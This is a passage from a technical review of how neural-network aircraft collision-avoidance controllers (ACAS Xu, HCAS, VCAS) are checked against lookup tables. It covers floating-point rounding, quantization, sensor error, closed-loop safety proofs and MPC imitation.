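*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still describes exact preimages as computationally infeasible in general. It uses approximate enumeration while training safety certificates, which are networks that mark the states from which a controller can avoid danger. Finding whole regions of violations at once reduces the number of training rounds. A complete list matters less here because a missed violation may require another round, but it does not produce a false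 safety claim as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

### Storing the table's regions exactly

The table's regions are easier to calculate than the network's, because the table is finite. Boniol and colleagues store them as binary decision diagrams. They write each grid state as 30 bits that give its position along six axes. The software reads these bits one at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches an answer. The diagram stores identical parts only once, which saves a great deal of space because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory.

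Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, for a total of about 12 MB. Boniol and colleagues checked the resulting program against every table entry. On a desktop computer, the program took 0.45 µs per advisory on average, compared with 1.58 µs for the neural networks.

The flight software rounds each input to the nearest stored state before it uses the diagram, so the controller also gives the table's advisory between grid points. Like the one-byte array for HCAS and VCAS, the diagram needs no network or safety net, and it stays small even for the ACAS Xu tables.

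The diagrams do not contain scores, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several intruders at once. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the lowest score for each state would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. A network can estimate scores using very little memory, but the box check would not be enough to verify those estimates because it compares only advisories.

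## Does the list of errors still hold in the deployed system?

A list of errors records where the network, as a particular program computes it, disagrees with one version of the table on the inputs that the developers searched. If the program, the table or the range of inputs changes before the system flies, the list may miss an error. The network's outputs can change even when its parameters stay the same, because computers do not all round numbers in the same way.

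### How rounding can change an advisory

In the invented example from the start, the table's two best scores were −3.1 for "strong left" and −3.2 for "weak left". Suppose a network reproduces both scores in exact arithmetic, and its last step for "weak left" is the sum 62.5 + 41.3 − 107. A computer that keeps only three significant digits gets a different result depending on the order of the steps:

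| Order | First step | Second step | Best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add first | 62.5 + 41.3 = 103.8, rounded to 104 | 104 − 107 = −3.0 | weak left |
| Subtract first | 62.5 − 107 = −44.5 | −44.5 + 41.3 = −3.2 | strong left |

A sweep that subtracts first finds no error here, so the safety net has no entry for this input. If the flight software adds first, it gives the wrong advisory, and the safety net doesn't correct it.

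Neural network software usually works with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, so the errors are much smaller, but they arise in the same way. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding can also make a function fall where it should rise. SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1), should rise with x, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

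Developers do not always control the order of operations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes, including parallel processing, libraries that choose the fastest algorithm at run time, and software that merges layers to save time. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record the order of operations, so a proof about the network in an ONNX file may not hold for the program that runs it.

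### Verified networks that failed when they ran

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such failures in image classifiers. They used the verifier MIPVerify, which checks whether any small change to an image alters the network's answer. They darkened each image until it only just passed, used MIPVerify to find the nearby image where the correct answer's lead over the others was smallest, and then made tiny random changes to that image. They tried 64 images on five programs that compute the same network in different ways. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. Of these cases, 32 came from a fast method called Winograd on a graphics card and 8 from plain matrix multiplication on the same card.

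These images were chosen to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify accepts. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much rounding matters for more typical inputs. He tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and is formally proved correct, on the assumption that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, he found false certificates only for image changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the sizes for which people use the certifier, 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none.

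Murray then changed one network's parameters to add a million to every node in the last hidden layer and cancel the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced false certificates for at least 2.5% and 7.9% of certified images.

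Szász and colleagues also built networks to mislead verifiers. One was 98.11% accurate at one numerical precision and 0.11% accurate at another. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected this, including DeepPoly, which Damour and colleagues used for their box check. Another network, running on a graphics card, was 0.11% accurate when it classified one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it classified ten at a time. The verifiers did detect that one, but it shows why developers should not assume that a network will behave in flight as it did in a sweep. A sweep usually runs many inputs together for speed, while a controller handles one state at a time.

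Nobody has deliberately built collision avoidance networks to behave this way, so rounding would probably change very few of their advisories. If the flight program's scores differ from the workstation's by less than r, the earlier argument about the gap between scores shows that the advisory can change only where the workstation's best score leads by less than 2r. If r were one millionth and the leads were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the advisory could change at about 73 of the 36.5 million VCAS grid points. To claim full agreement, developers would still have to store the answers for all 73, which would take about 20 kB.

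Proving a value for r is the difficult part. Murray derives such a bound for networks with ReLU layers and adds it to the lead that the certifier requires. The larger lead removed few certificates on most of his test networks. The bound depends on the number format and assumes standard rounding, so developers have to confirm that the flight computer uses the same format and rounding.

Another approach is to verify the program's source code, which specifies the arithmetic more closely. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

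### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Developers can shrink a network by quantizing it, which means storing its parameters with fewer possible values, often as 8-bit integers. Integer sums do not depend on the order in which the numbers are added, as long as the total fits in the available bits. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this makes results easier to reproduce. But the quantized network is a different function from the original, with different errors.

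In the one-dimensional example, suppose the score for "turn" exceeds the score for "clear" by 2.15 − 0.05 × range. The network then switches to "clear" at 43 and is right at every grid point. If the 8-bit format stores weights in steps of 1/128, the weight 0.05 is rounded to 6/128, or 0.046875. The network now switches at about 45.9, so it gives "turn" at grid point 45, where the table gives "clear". The list made for the original network is empty, so it misses this error.

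Christensen and colleagues suggest quantization and pruning (removing parameters) as ways to make their safety nets smaller, but leave both to future work. Either change would require a new sweep. The sweep procedure could stay the same, whereas verifiers need different mathematical methods for integer networks.

### Rounding the state or interpolating the scores

The 2026 safety nets round each live state to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that the sweep has checked. Within the declared ranges, the controller gives the table's advisory for that grid point, provided the flight program computes the same function as the sweep.

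HCAS has a bearing value every 9°, so rounding to the nearest grid point can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 5,000 ft, this moves the intruder almost 400 ft sideways. Between 48,000 and 56,000 ft, rounding can also change the distance by up to 4,000 ft.

Christensen and colleagues say the original tables interpolate scores between grid points, and they describe rounding as a deliberate departure from this. But Julian and colleagues, whom they cite for this, write that their table uses the nearest point, and Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu in the same way. Developers need to establish which rule the version they are replacing uses, because the two rules can give different advisories. The scores below are invented.

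| Range | Strong left | Weak left | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (stored) | **10** | 8 | 0 |
| 42.5 (interpolated) | 5 | **8** | 5 |
| 45 (stored) | 0 | 8 | **10** |

With interpolation, the system gives "strong left" up to 41, "weak left" from 41 to 44, and "clear of conflict" above 44. With rounding, it goes straight from "strong left" to "clear of conflict" at 42.5. A safety net can therefore reproduce every stored advisory and still differ from a reference that interpolates between 41 and 44. The safety net would need scores to interpolate too, and the 2026 networks do not estimate them.

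### Sensor error

The controller acts on a measured state, which may round to a different grid point than the true state. Suppose the true range is 43, so the correct grid point is 45 and the table gives "clear". If the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the measured range is below 42.5 about 31% of the time. The software then rounds to 40 and gives "turn".

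The list of errors is still correct in this case, because a table that received the same measurement would also give "turn". But the full ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible states. Jia and Rinard note that this is why earlier networks learned the scores even though the system only needs to issue the best advisory.

With invented scores, the average can favour a different advisory from the one for the most likely state:

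| Possible range | Probability | Score for "clear" | Score for "turn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.6 | **2** | 1 |
| 40 | 0.4 | −10 | **0** |
| Weighted average | | −2.8 | **0.6** |

Range 45 is more likely, and "clear" is the better advisory there, but "clear" would be a serious mistake if the true range were 40. The averaged scores therefore favour "turn". A safety net that stores only advisories would look up the most likely state and give "clear". Weighting each state's advisory by its probability would not help, because "clear" would still get 0.6 against 0.4 for "turn". The sweep can't detect this problem, since the network and table agree at both grid points.

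Julian and colleagues' network outperformed the table in simulations that included sensor noise. But that network estimated scores, so the result does not show how a safety net without scores would perform.

### Inputs outside the declared ranges

A sweep covers only the ranges that the developers declared. For HCAS and VCAS, these are narrower than the ranges in the ACAS X standards:

| Input | HCAS or VCAS | ACAS X standards |
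|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | up to 56,000 ft | up to about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Speed of each aircraft | 200 ft/s only | 0 to about 1,013 ft/s |
| Relative altitude | ±8,000 ft | ±10,000 ft |
| Vertical rates | ±6,000 ft/min | ±10,000 ft/min |

Two aircraft flying towards each other at the maximum speed close at about 2,025 ft/s, so they would take 14 seconds to go from 85,000 to 56,000 ft apart. The HCAS list does not cover any of that time.

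Software can detect these inputs by comparing each value with its declared range. Christensen and colleagues leave the response to the surrounding system, which could, for example, hand over to another collision avoidance system. The range check must come before the rounding, because rounding would change a distance of 80,000 ft to 56,000 ft and a speed of 400 ft/s to 200 ft/s, and both would then pass.

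### Which changes require a new search

| Change | Why the old list may miss errors | What developers must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, quantization or pruning | the network has different parameters | the whole sweep |
| New compiler, library or processor | the program may round or order sums differently | the whole sweep, with the new program |
| Revised table | the right answer changes at some grid points | a comparison of the two tables, or a new sweep |
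| Wider ranges or a finer grid | nobody has checked the added inputs | a sweep of the added inputs |

A new version of the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, may reorder a calculation to make it faster. Retraining changes the network even if the data and settings stay the same. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating a training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%.

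If the table is revised, developers can update the safety net without running the network again. They compare the old and new tables and, wherever the advisory changed, store the new advisory in the safety net. At every point still outside the safety net, the network matched the old table and the advisory is unchanged, so the network also matches the new table. However, this increases memory use. If 1% of the VCAS advisories changed, it could add about 365,000 entries, or roughly 100 MB in the current format. Retraining the network would probably make the safety net smaller but would require a full sweep.

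The script that builds each new version of the software can also generate the grid, run the sweep, write the entries and test the combined controller. A sweep of HCAS or VCAS takes less than a minute, so developers could run it after every change. The box check is much harder to repeat because the exact solvers take days even for a single pair of speeds. A person must judge whether the revised table is acceptable and whether the declared ranges still suit the aircraft.

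### Sweeping the final program on the flight computer

Christensen and colleagues measured their running times on a workstation. European certification guidance sets separate objectives for the trained network and for the version that runs on the aircraft. The most direct way to connect the two is to repeat the sweep with the final program on the flight computer or an exact simulation of it.

Such a sweep would find every grid point where the compiler, the number format, quantization or the tie-breaking rule changed the advisory. It would also find stored entries that the flight software cannot look up. If the flight computer were a hundred times slower than the workstation, checking the combined controllers would take a little over an hour for HCAS and about two days for VCAS.

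The sweep settles these questions only if the program always gives the same output for the same input. If parallel calculations can finish in a different order on each run, the sweep records only one of the possible advisories for each grid point, and even repeated sweeps could miss a rare advisory. Developers can prevent this by fixing the order of operations and running one state at a time, as the controller does in flight.

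The code that rounds live states to grid points also needs testing, because a sweep of the grid points never gives it a value between them. The software can round each input separately, and a 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a program can check them all.

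## Does correcting every disagreement make the aircraft safe?

A controller with a complete safety net gives the table's advisories, so it avoids collisions only as well as the table does. Correcting every disagreement removes the network's mistakes, but it also removes any improvements on the table and keeps the table's faults. Comparing single advisories does not show where the aircraft end up, so developers have to study how an encounter unfolds to find out which disagreements are dangerous.

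### When the network did better than the table

In 2018, Julian and colleagues simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise to compare their ACAS Xu networks with the table. They ran 1.5 million encounters for their first, large network. After updating the table, they ran 10 million for three versions of the 45 smaller networks.

| | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Alerts | Reversed advisories | Split alerts |
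|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 154.6 | 55.5% | 0.74% | not measured |
| Large network | 127.2 | 53.1% | 0.69% | not measured |
| Updated table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.7% |
| 45 small networks, first version | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.0% |
| 45 small networks, second version | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.5% |
| 45 small networks, final version | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.0% |

The large network gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of grid points, yet it had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. Disagreements can also do harm: the first version of the small networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the updated table. The final version did better than the table on every measure except reversals, but it had only about 21 fewer near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters, a difference that chance could explain.

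Julian and colleagues show two encounters in which the network avoided a near mid-air collision by disagreeing with the table. In one, it alerted seven seconds earlier than the table. In the other, it turned the aircraft in a different direction, and a safety net would have replaced that turn with the table's.

One good outcome does not prove that the network's advisory was the better choice, because the table's scores are averages over many possible movements of both aircraft. An advisory with a worse average can still turn out well in a particular encounter. But the totals show that a perfect copy of the updated table, including its scores, would have 147.2 near mid-air collisions per million encounters, clearly fewer than the first small networks and slightly more than the final ones.

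### Faults that a perfect copy inherits

The table's advisories are the best ones only for the model and penalties its designers chose. The first ACAS Xu table often produced split alerts, in which the system declares an encounter clear and then alerts again. Julian and colleagues had not included split alerts in their original performance measures. Even the updated table produced them in 9.7% of encounters, more often than any of the networks trained on it.

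VCAS has a different fault. When a near mid-air collision is imminent and unavoidable, its calculated policy tends to give "clear of conflict". This is consistent with its penalties, since an alert would add another penalty without preventing the collision. A network that copied the policy perfectly would also tend to give this advisory seconds before a collision. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) works around the fault by using the advisory for six seconds before loss of horizontal separation whenever fewer than six seconds remain.

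A sweep can't detect either fault, because it counts the table's advisory as correct.

### Testing advisories against a safety criterion

The same 2019 work tested VCAS networks against a *safe region* for each advisory, rather than against the table. An advisory's safe region is the set of intruder positions that cannot lead to a near mid-air collision if the aircraft keeps following that advisory.

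Suppose the aircraft is flying level, and an intruder is flying level 150 ft above it, 10 seconds from loss of horizontal separation. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s², the aircraft's height gain after t seconds is

25t − 25² / (2 × 8), once it has reached 25 ft/s

After 10 seconds, the aircraft has climbed about 211 ft and is 61 ft above the intruder. This separation is less than the required 100 ft, so the intruder is outside the safe region.

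However, the system can change its advisory every second. After one second, the aircraft has climbed only 4 ft. If the system then orders a strong descent at 1,500 ft/min, the aircraft will be about 320 ft below the intruder when horizontal separation is lost. The climb advisory is therefore *safeable*, meaning a later change of advisory can still prevent the collision. The full definition also accounts for the most extreme ways a pilot could follow the first advisory during that second.

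If a controller gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable region never causes a near mid-air collision, provided the aircraft moves as the model assumes. The researchers used Reluplex to search for states where a network gives an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one exists. Reluplex needs linear constraints, so they replaced the curved boundaries with straight lines that made the unsafe region slightly larger. They also divided the aircraft's vertical speeds into 100 ranges.

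This produced 42,032 checks, which took 11 hours on nine processor threads. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper prints 9.14%). The network gave "clear of conflict" in 2,605 of these counterexamples, about two thirds. Some of these revealed that the network gave "clear of conflict" across a large area where a collision was imminent.

Many other counterexamples arose because the criterion was strict. At some points, the region where the network must not advise a climb touches the region where it must not advise a descent. The network must switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, and even a tiny offset produces a counterexample. A table that rounds to the nearest grid point would usually fail there too, because it can switch only halfway between stored values. Julian and colleagues proposed a looser criterion based on regions that at least two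 advisories can make safe, but had not yet established whether it would remove the spurious counterexamples.

The check also covers states that no real encounter may ever reach, because the network's earlier advisories would have steered the aircraft elsewhere.

### Following every encounter forward

Closed-loop analysis deals with this by modelling the controller and the aircraft together. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small cells and use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory a network might give in each cell. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, they calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeat this until the set of reachable cells includes a near mid-air collision or stops changing. If the set stops changing and includes no near mid-air collision, the system is safe at all later times under the model.

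In one example VCAS cell, a level intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the aircraft, which is climbing at 0 to 1 ft/s. In the simplest version of the model, an advisory to descend lowers the aircraft's vertical speed by 12.2 ft/s over the next second, which puts the intruder 205 to 216 ft above it. If the network might also advise a climb somewhere in the cell, the intruder could instead be 193 to 204 ft above. The analysis keeps both ranges for the whole cell, including combinations of state and advisory that the real network never produces. It can therefore find a collision that could not happen, so a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe.

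The VCAS analysis used 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time for the network checks. It showed that the aircraft would be at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. HCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours, and the analysis proved a horizontal separation of 1,046 ft. Both proofs depend on the assumed movements:

| System | The proof succeeds if | The proof fails if |
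|---|---|---|
| VCAS | vertical acceleration is within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | it can differ by 6 ft/s² |
| VCAS | the pilot responds at once | the pilot can take three seconds |
| HCAS | the aircraft flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s | both fly at the same speed |
| HCAS | the measured position is exact | it can be wrong by 5% of the distance |

A pilot who responds late may still be climbing on an old advisory when the network advises a descent. The aircraft then passes above the intruder, the network reverses its advisory, and the pilot is again following the wrong one. Adding an online penalty to prevent a second reversal made the proof succeed. With position errors, many cells could produce both "strong left" and "strong right", so the modelled network could keep reversing until the aircraft collided.

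At equal speeds, the approximation let the intruder come closer than it really could. But an intruder that can outmanoeuvre the aircraft can catch it whatever the controller advises. Even a perfect table can't prevent this, so any guarantee has to assume limits on what the intruder can do.

The VCAS proof also shows that many disagreements can be harmless. With an agreement rate of 94.9%, the networks in this analysis disagree with the table at roughly 48,000 of the 935,000 grid points that remain when the intruder's vertical rate is left out. Under the model, none of these disagreements can lead to a near mid-air collision within the analysed ranges.

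Clavière and colleagues object that this method checks the aircraft's positions only at separate moments. In their example, the aircraft flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. Flying head-on, they close by 1,300 ft in one second, enough to cross the 1,000 ft collision circle between two checks. Their analysis therefore also encloses every position between control decisions.

Clavière and colleagues applied the method to the ACAS Xu networks for two aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder flies straight and appears 8,000 ft away. They divided its possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells, then split any cell they could not prove safe into smaller ones, up to two times. After 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states. The share was about 75% when the intruder approached from the left or right, and 85–100% for other directions. They could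 not determine whether the remaining states were safe. They suggest that a runtime monitor could switch to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in one of these states.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran instead start from collisions and work backwards to see whether the networks could have led the aircraft there. They assume, in the controller's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

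1. Divide all collision states into small sets by position, heading and speed, by previous advisory, and by whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or losing vertical separation.
2. For each set, calculate where the two aircraft were one second earlier if the controlled aircraft was following that advisory.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them and keep only the states where a network really gives the advisory.
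4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is beyond the system's range.
5. If the search gets that far back, take a starting state from the path it found and replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

Bak and Tran covered speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the controlled aircraft and up to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder, which gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states. The search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. They also replayed the encounters with the original networks, which produced collisions too.

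In one collision, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. But even the fastest intruder takes at least 46 seconds to cover the current range head-on, and the slowest aircraft flies more than 4,600 ft in that time. The two need to be only 500 ft apart to avoid a collision, so better advisories might have prevented this one without a longer range.

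In another case, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. A network can reduce the total number of collisions in simulation and still cause some new ones. In a third case, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the collision.

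They compared their backward search with random simulation under the same assumptions. For aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulations found 17 collisions on average. For aircraft losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven collisions in 150 million simulations. The controlled aircraft never flew faster than 343 ft/s in those seven or so collisions, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 ft/s.

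Bak and Tran proved that a version of the controller with rounded inputs was safe at speeds above 1,000 ft/s. However, the proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. At those speeds, two aircraft can get up to 2,400 ft closer between checks, so the proof could miss a brief near mid-air collision. The collisions they found are still valid, because the aircraft are too close at a moment that the analysis checks.

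Their work shows that the networks can cause collisions, but not whether disagreements with the table are responsible. To find out, developers would have to replay the same encounters using the table instead of the networks. If the aircraft then avoided the collision, a safety net would prevent it too. If the aircraft still turned into the intruder's path, correcting every disagreement would not remove the fault.

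### How likely is a collision?

A forward analysis that allows any movement within some bounds gives a very unlikely collision the same weight as a common one. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate an upper bound on the probability of a collision instead. (Guy Katz led the separate work on Reluplex.) They divide the VCAS state space into cells and assign a probability of 1 to every cell that contains a near mid-air collision. For any other cell c, the bound is

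P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · P(cᵢ)

The maximum covers every advisory a that the network might give in the cell. Each pᵢ is the probability of a particular combination of accelerations by the two aircraft, and cᵢ is the most dangerous cell that combination could lead to. The calculation therefore assumes the worst advisory and the worst position within each cell.

In the model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The pilot responds to each advisory one second late and, after any alert, has a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction.

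Large cells make these worst cases too pessimistic. For an intruder descending at 90 ft/s, the first bound was 1, which rules nothing out. Splitting the 340,000 cells into 12 million lowered the bound to 0.0268, with no change to the networks or the model of the aircraft.

The analysis of the whole system took about ten days. It showed that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation. If both aircraft start in level flight, it is below 0.0473. Comparing these figures with a limit per flight hour requires knowing how often such encounters occur.

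Sydney Katz and colleagues also estimated the probabilities for the lookup table. These estimates followed the same pattern as the bounds for the networks and were only slightly lower. Under this pilot model, correcting every disagreement would still leave a risk of collision. The method also revealed a bounds error in the program that generated the networks' policy, an error the researchers say would have been easy to overlook.

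### Proving a rule first

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, divides the safety proof into two parts. Both use a *control envelope*, a rule that defines the set of actions allowed in each state. Researchers first prove that any controller that follows the rule is safe. A verifier then checks that the network always follows it.

Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the rear car can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every second. Braking uses 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m of the gap. Coasting for a second before braking uses another 10 m, so the envelope allows coasting only if the gap is larger than 20 m. If the gap exceeds the braking distance now and the controller follows the envelope, the gap will still exceed the braking distance a second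 later. The same argument applies to every later second, so the guarantee has no time limit.

The verifier then has to check only one decision at a time, to confirm that the network chooses an allowed action in every state where the gap exceeds the braking distance. If a reference table selects coasting at 50 m and the network selects braking, they disagree, but the envelope allows both actions. Coasting at 15 m is unsafe even if the table and the network both select it.

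In aircraft collision avoidance, the envelope has curved boundaries, which most network verifiers can't handle. A companion method called Mosaic approximates them with straight ones and checks the doubtful regions exactly. For VCAS-type networks, Teuber and colleagues proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios, and in others found every region where the network violates the envelope. These lists of regions are complete, as a list of disagreements can be, but they record breaches of a safety rule instead. Some breaches may never lead to a collision, because an envelope can exclude safe actions.

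### Correct every disagreement or only the hazardous ones?

Correcting every disagreement lets developers rely on the safety evidence for the table instead of predicting what happens in flight. However, the corrections use memory even where a disagreement is harmless, and they remove any improvements the network had made.

Correcting only hazardous disagreements could save a lot of memory. If a tenth of the VCAS disagreements were hazardous, the stored answers would shrink from 221 MiB to about 22 MiB. At full ACAS Xu scale and the HCAS error rate, the stored answers would fit into the flight management computer only if at most about one disagreement in seven needed correcting.

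Developers can identify hazardous disagreements only with a valid model of the pilot, the aircraft and the intruder. Under Julian and Kochenderfer's model with an immediate pilot response, none of the VCAS disagreements in the analysed ranges needs correcting. If the pilot can take three seconds to respond, the safety proof fails for the same networks and table, and developers can no longer assume that the same disagreements are all harmless.

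Disagreements that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose two disagreements in the same encounter each delay a turn by one second. With either delay alone, the aircraft pass 550 ft apart, but with both, they pass 450 ft apart. Developers could leave either disagreement uncorrected, but not both. They therefore have to analyse the complete controller with its reduced safety net, and repeat the analysis whenever they remove more entries from the net. A reduced safety net also leaves the table's faults in place wherever the network reproduces them, unless developers supply better answers.

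For systems the size of HCAS and VCAS, correcting every disagreement is better because the full list fits in memory. It also simplifies the safety analysis. If the flight software rounds its inputs to the grid, the corrected controller gives the table's advisory in every state the table covers, so developers can analyse the table in closed loop without a neural network verifier. The result remains valid after retraining as long as they repeat the sweep and update the safety net. If they find that the network's advisory is better in some states, they can change the table and test the new version before any aircraft uses it.

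At full scale, developers may not have enough memory to correct every disagreement. They should then store every disagreement that the closed-loop analysis can't prove harmless, even if the proof failed only because the approximation was too coarse.

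## What can be identified when there is no complete reference?

Few controllers copy a complete table of correct actions. Sometimes engineers can calculate the right action for any single state but can't store all the answers. With camera images, they usually know the right output only for images that someone has labelled. In these cases, a search can still put an upper bound on the size of the errors or find examples of them, but it can rarely list them all.

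### When the right action can be computed but not stored

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the machine to predict the effects of possible action sequences over the next few steps. It solves an optimisation problem to find the best sequence that stays within the machine's limits, applies the first action and then starts again. This works well in chemical plants, where there is plenty of time between actions. A power converter may need a new action ten thousand times a second, so engineers train a network to imitate the MPC.

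For simple models, engineers can calculate every answer in advance and store it as a map of regions, each with its own formula. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and limits. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) cites a system with only two state variables whose map took up 518 kB, compared with 17 kB for a network.

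The action here is a continuous number, which a network almost never reproduces exactly. Nearly every state would count as a disagreement, so developers have to set a tolerance τ:

D(τ) = {x ∈ X : |N(x) − T(x)| > τ}

T(x) is now the MPC's action. Let γ be the largest deviation |N(x) − T(x)| anywhere in the domain. If γ is no greater than τ, D(τ) is empty.

Mixed-integer programming can find γ. It solves optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU node receives a value v between −L and U. Its output z satisfies four inequalities, where β is either 0 or 1:

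z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ v + L(1 − β), z ≤ Uβ

The constraints force z to equal v when β is 1 and to equal 0 when β is 0. Similar constraints can describe the MPC's action, with one such variable for each limit to record whether the limit affects the solution. The solver then looks for the state where the two actions are furthest apart. It first lets each β take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the deviation. It then fixes them at 0 or 1, case by case, until the bound meets the largest deviation it has found.

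Suppose x runs from 0 to 2, the best action is x capped at 1, and the network computes 0.9x − 0.8 · max(0, x − 1). The deviation is 0.1x up to x = 1 and 0.2 − 0.1x after that, so the largest deviation, γ, is 0.1, at x = 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the network passes everywhere. With a tolerance of 0.05, it fails between 0.5 and 1.5, which is half the domain, but the solver returns only the value 0.1 and the state x = 1. Another network with the same γ might fail only between 0.99 and 1.01, so γ does not provide the intervals that a safety net needs.

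### Results for a power converter

Schwan and colleagues tested this on a converter with two state variables, current and voltage. The action is the share of time a switch stays on, from 0 to 1. They designed an MPC that tolerates any disturbance of up to 0.1 in this action, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 nodes on 5,000 of its outputs.

The largest deviation was 0.073, so the network's error never exceeds a disturbance that the MPC was designed to handle. This proves that the converter stays within its limits and settles close to its target from any state where the MPC has a solution. The developers don't need a list of errors because there is nothing to correct at this tolerance.

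A second network imitated an ordinary MPC without the built-in tolerance. Its largest deviation was 0.24, at a current of 0 and 6.79 volts. Schwan and colleagues still proved that this network brings the converter to its target, at least from nearby states, by checking that every action reduces the remaining cost. As with the VCAS disagreements, a large error can be harmless. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, likewise note that an error above their safe threshold would prevent convergence only if it also occurred in a particularly bad place.

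As with other exact methods, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of nodes. It does not depend directly on the number of state variables, which limits a sweep. Statistical testing is not necessarily quicker. Schwan and colleagues cite a study that needed about 500 hours to show stability with a probability of 99%.

Developers could get closer to a list of wrong inputs by dividing the domain into cells and finding the largest deviation in each. They could then flag every cell where that deviation exceeds the tolerance, which would be a sound identification. The controller would need another source of answers for the flagged cells, such as the original optimisation if there is time to run it.

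### When the model is nonlinear

The exact method needs a model made of linear pieces. For other models, developers have to approximate, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) studies a pump that controls the water levels in two connected tanks. A neural network proposes ten pump settings at a time. The network's plan met all the limits in 38.56% of 6,372 states where the MPC has a solution. A correction procedure raised this to 99.92%, failing in about five states. Computing a corrected plan took 1.3 ms, compared with 140 ms for the full optimisation.

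They then divided the domain into regions and bounded the extra cost of the corrected plan compared with the best one. In most of the domain, the extra cost stayed within an allowance that grows with distance from the target. The doubtful regions were close to the target, where the allowance is almost zero. This map is more useful than a single worst case because it shows which regions are in doubt.

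However, each bound relies on 165 random samples, which give 99% confidence that it holds for at least 95% of the states in its region. Across the 200 regions, up to two bounds on average could fall short of that 95%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the stability proof needs a bound that holds at every state, so the sampled bounds do not establish stability by themselves.

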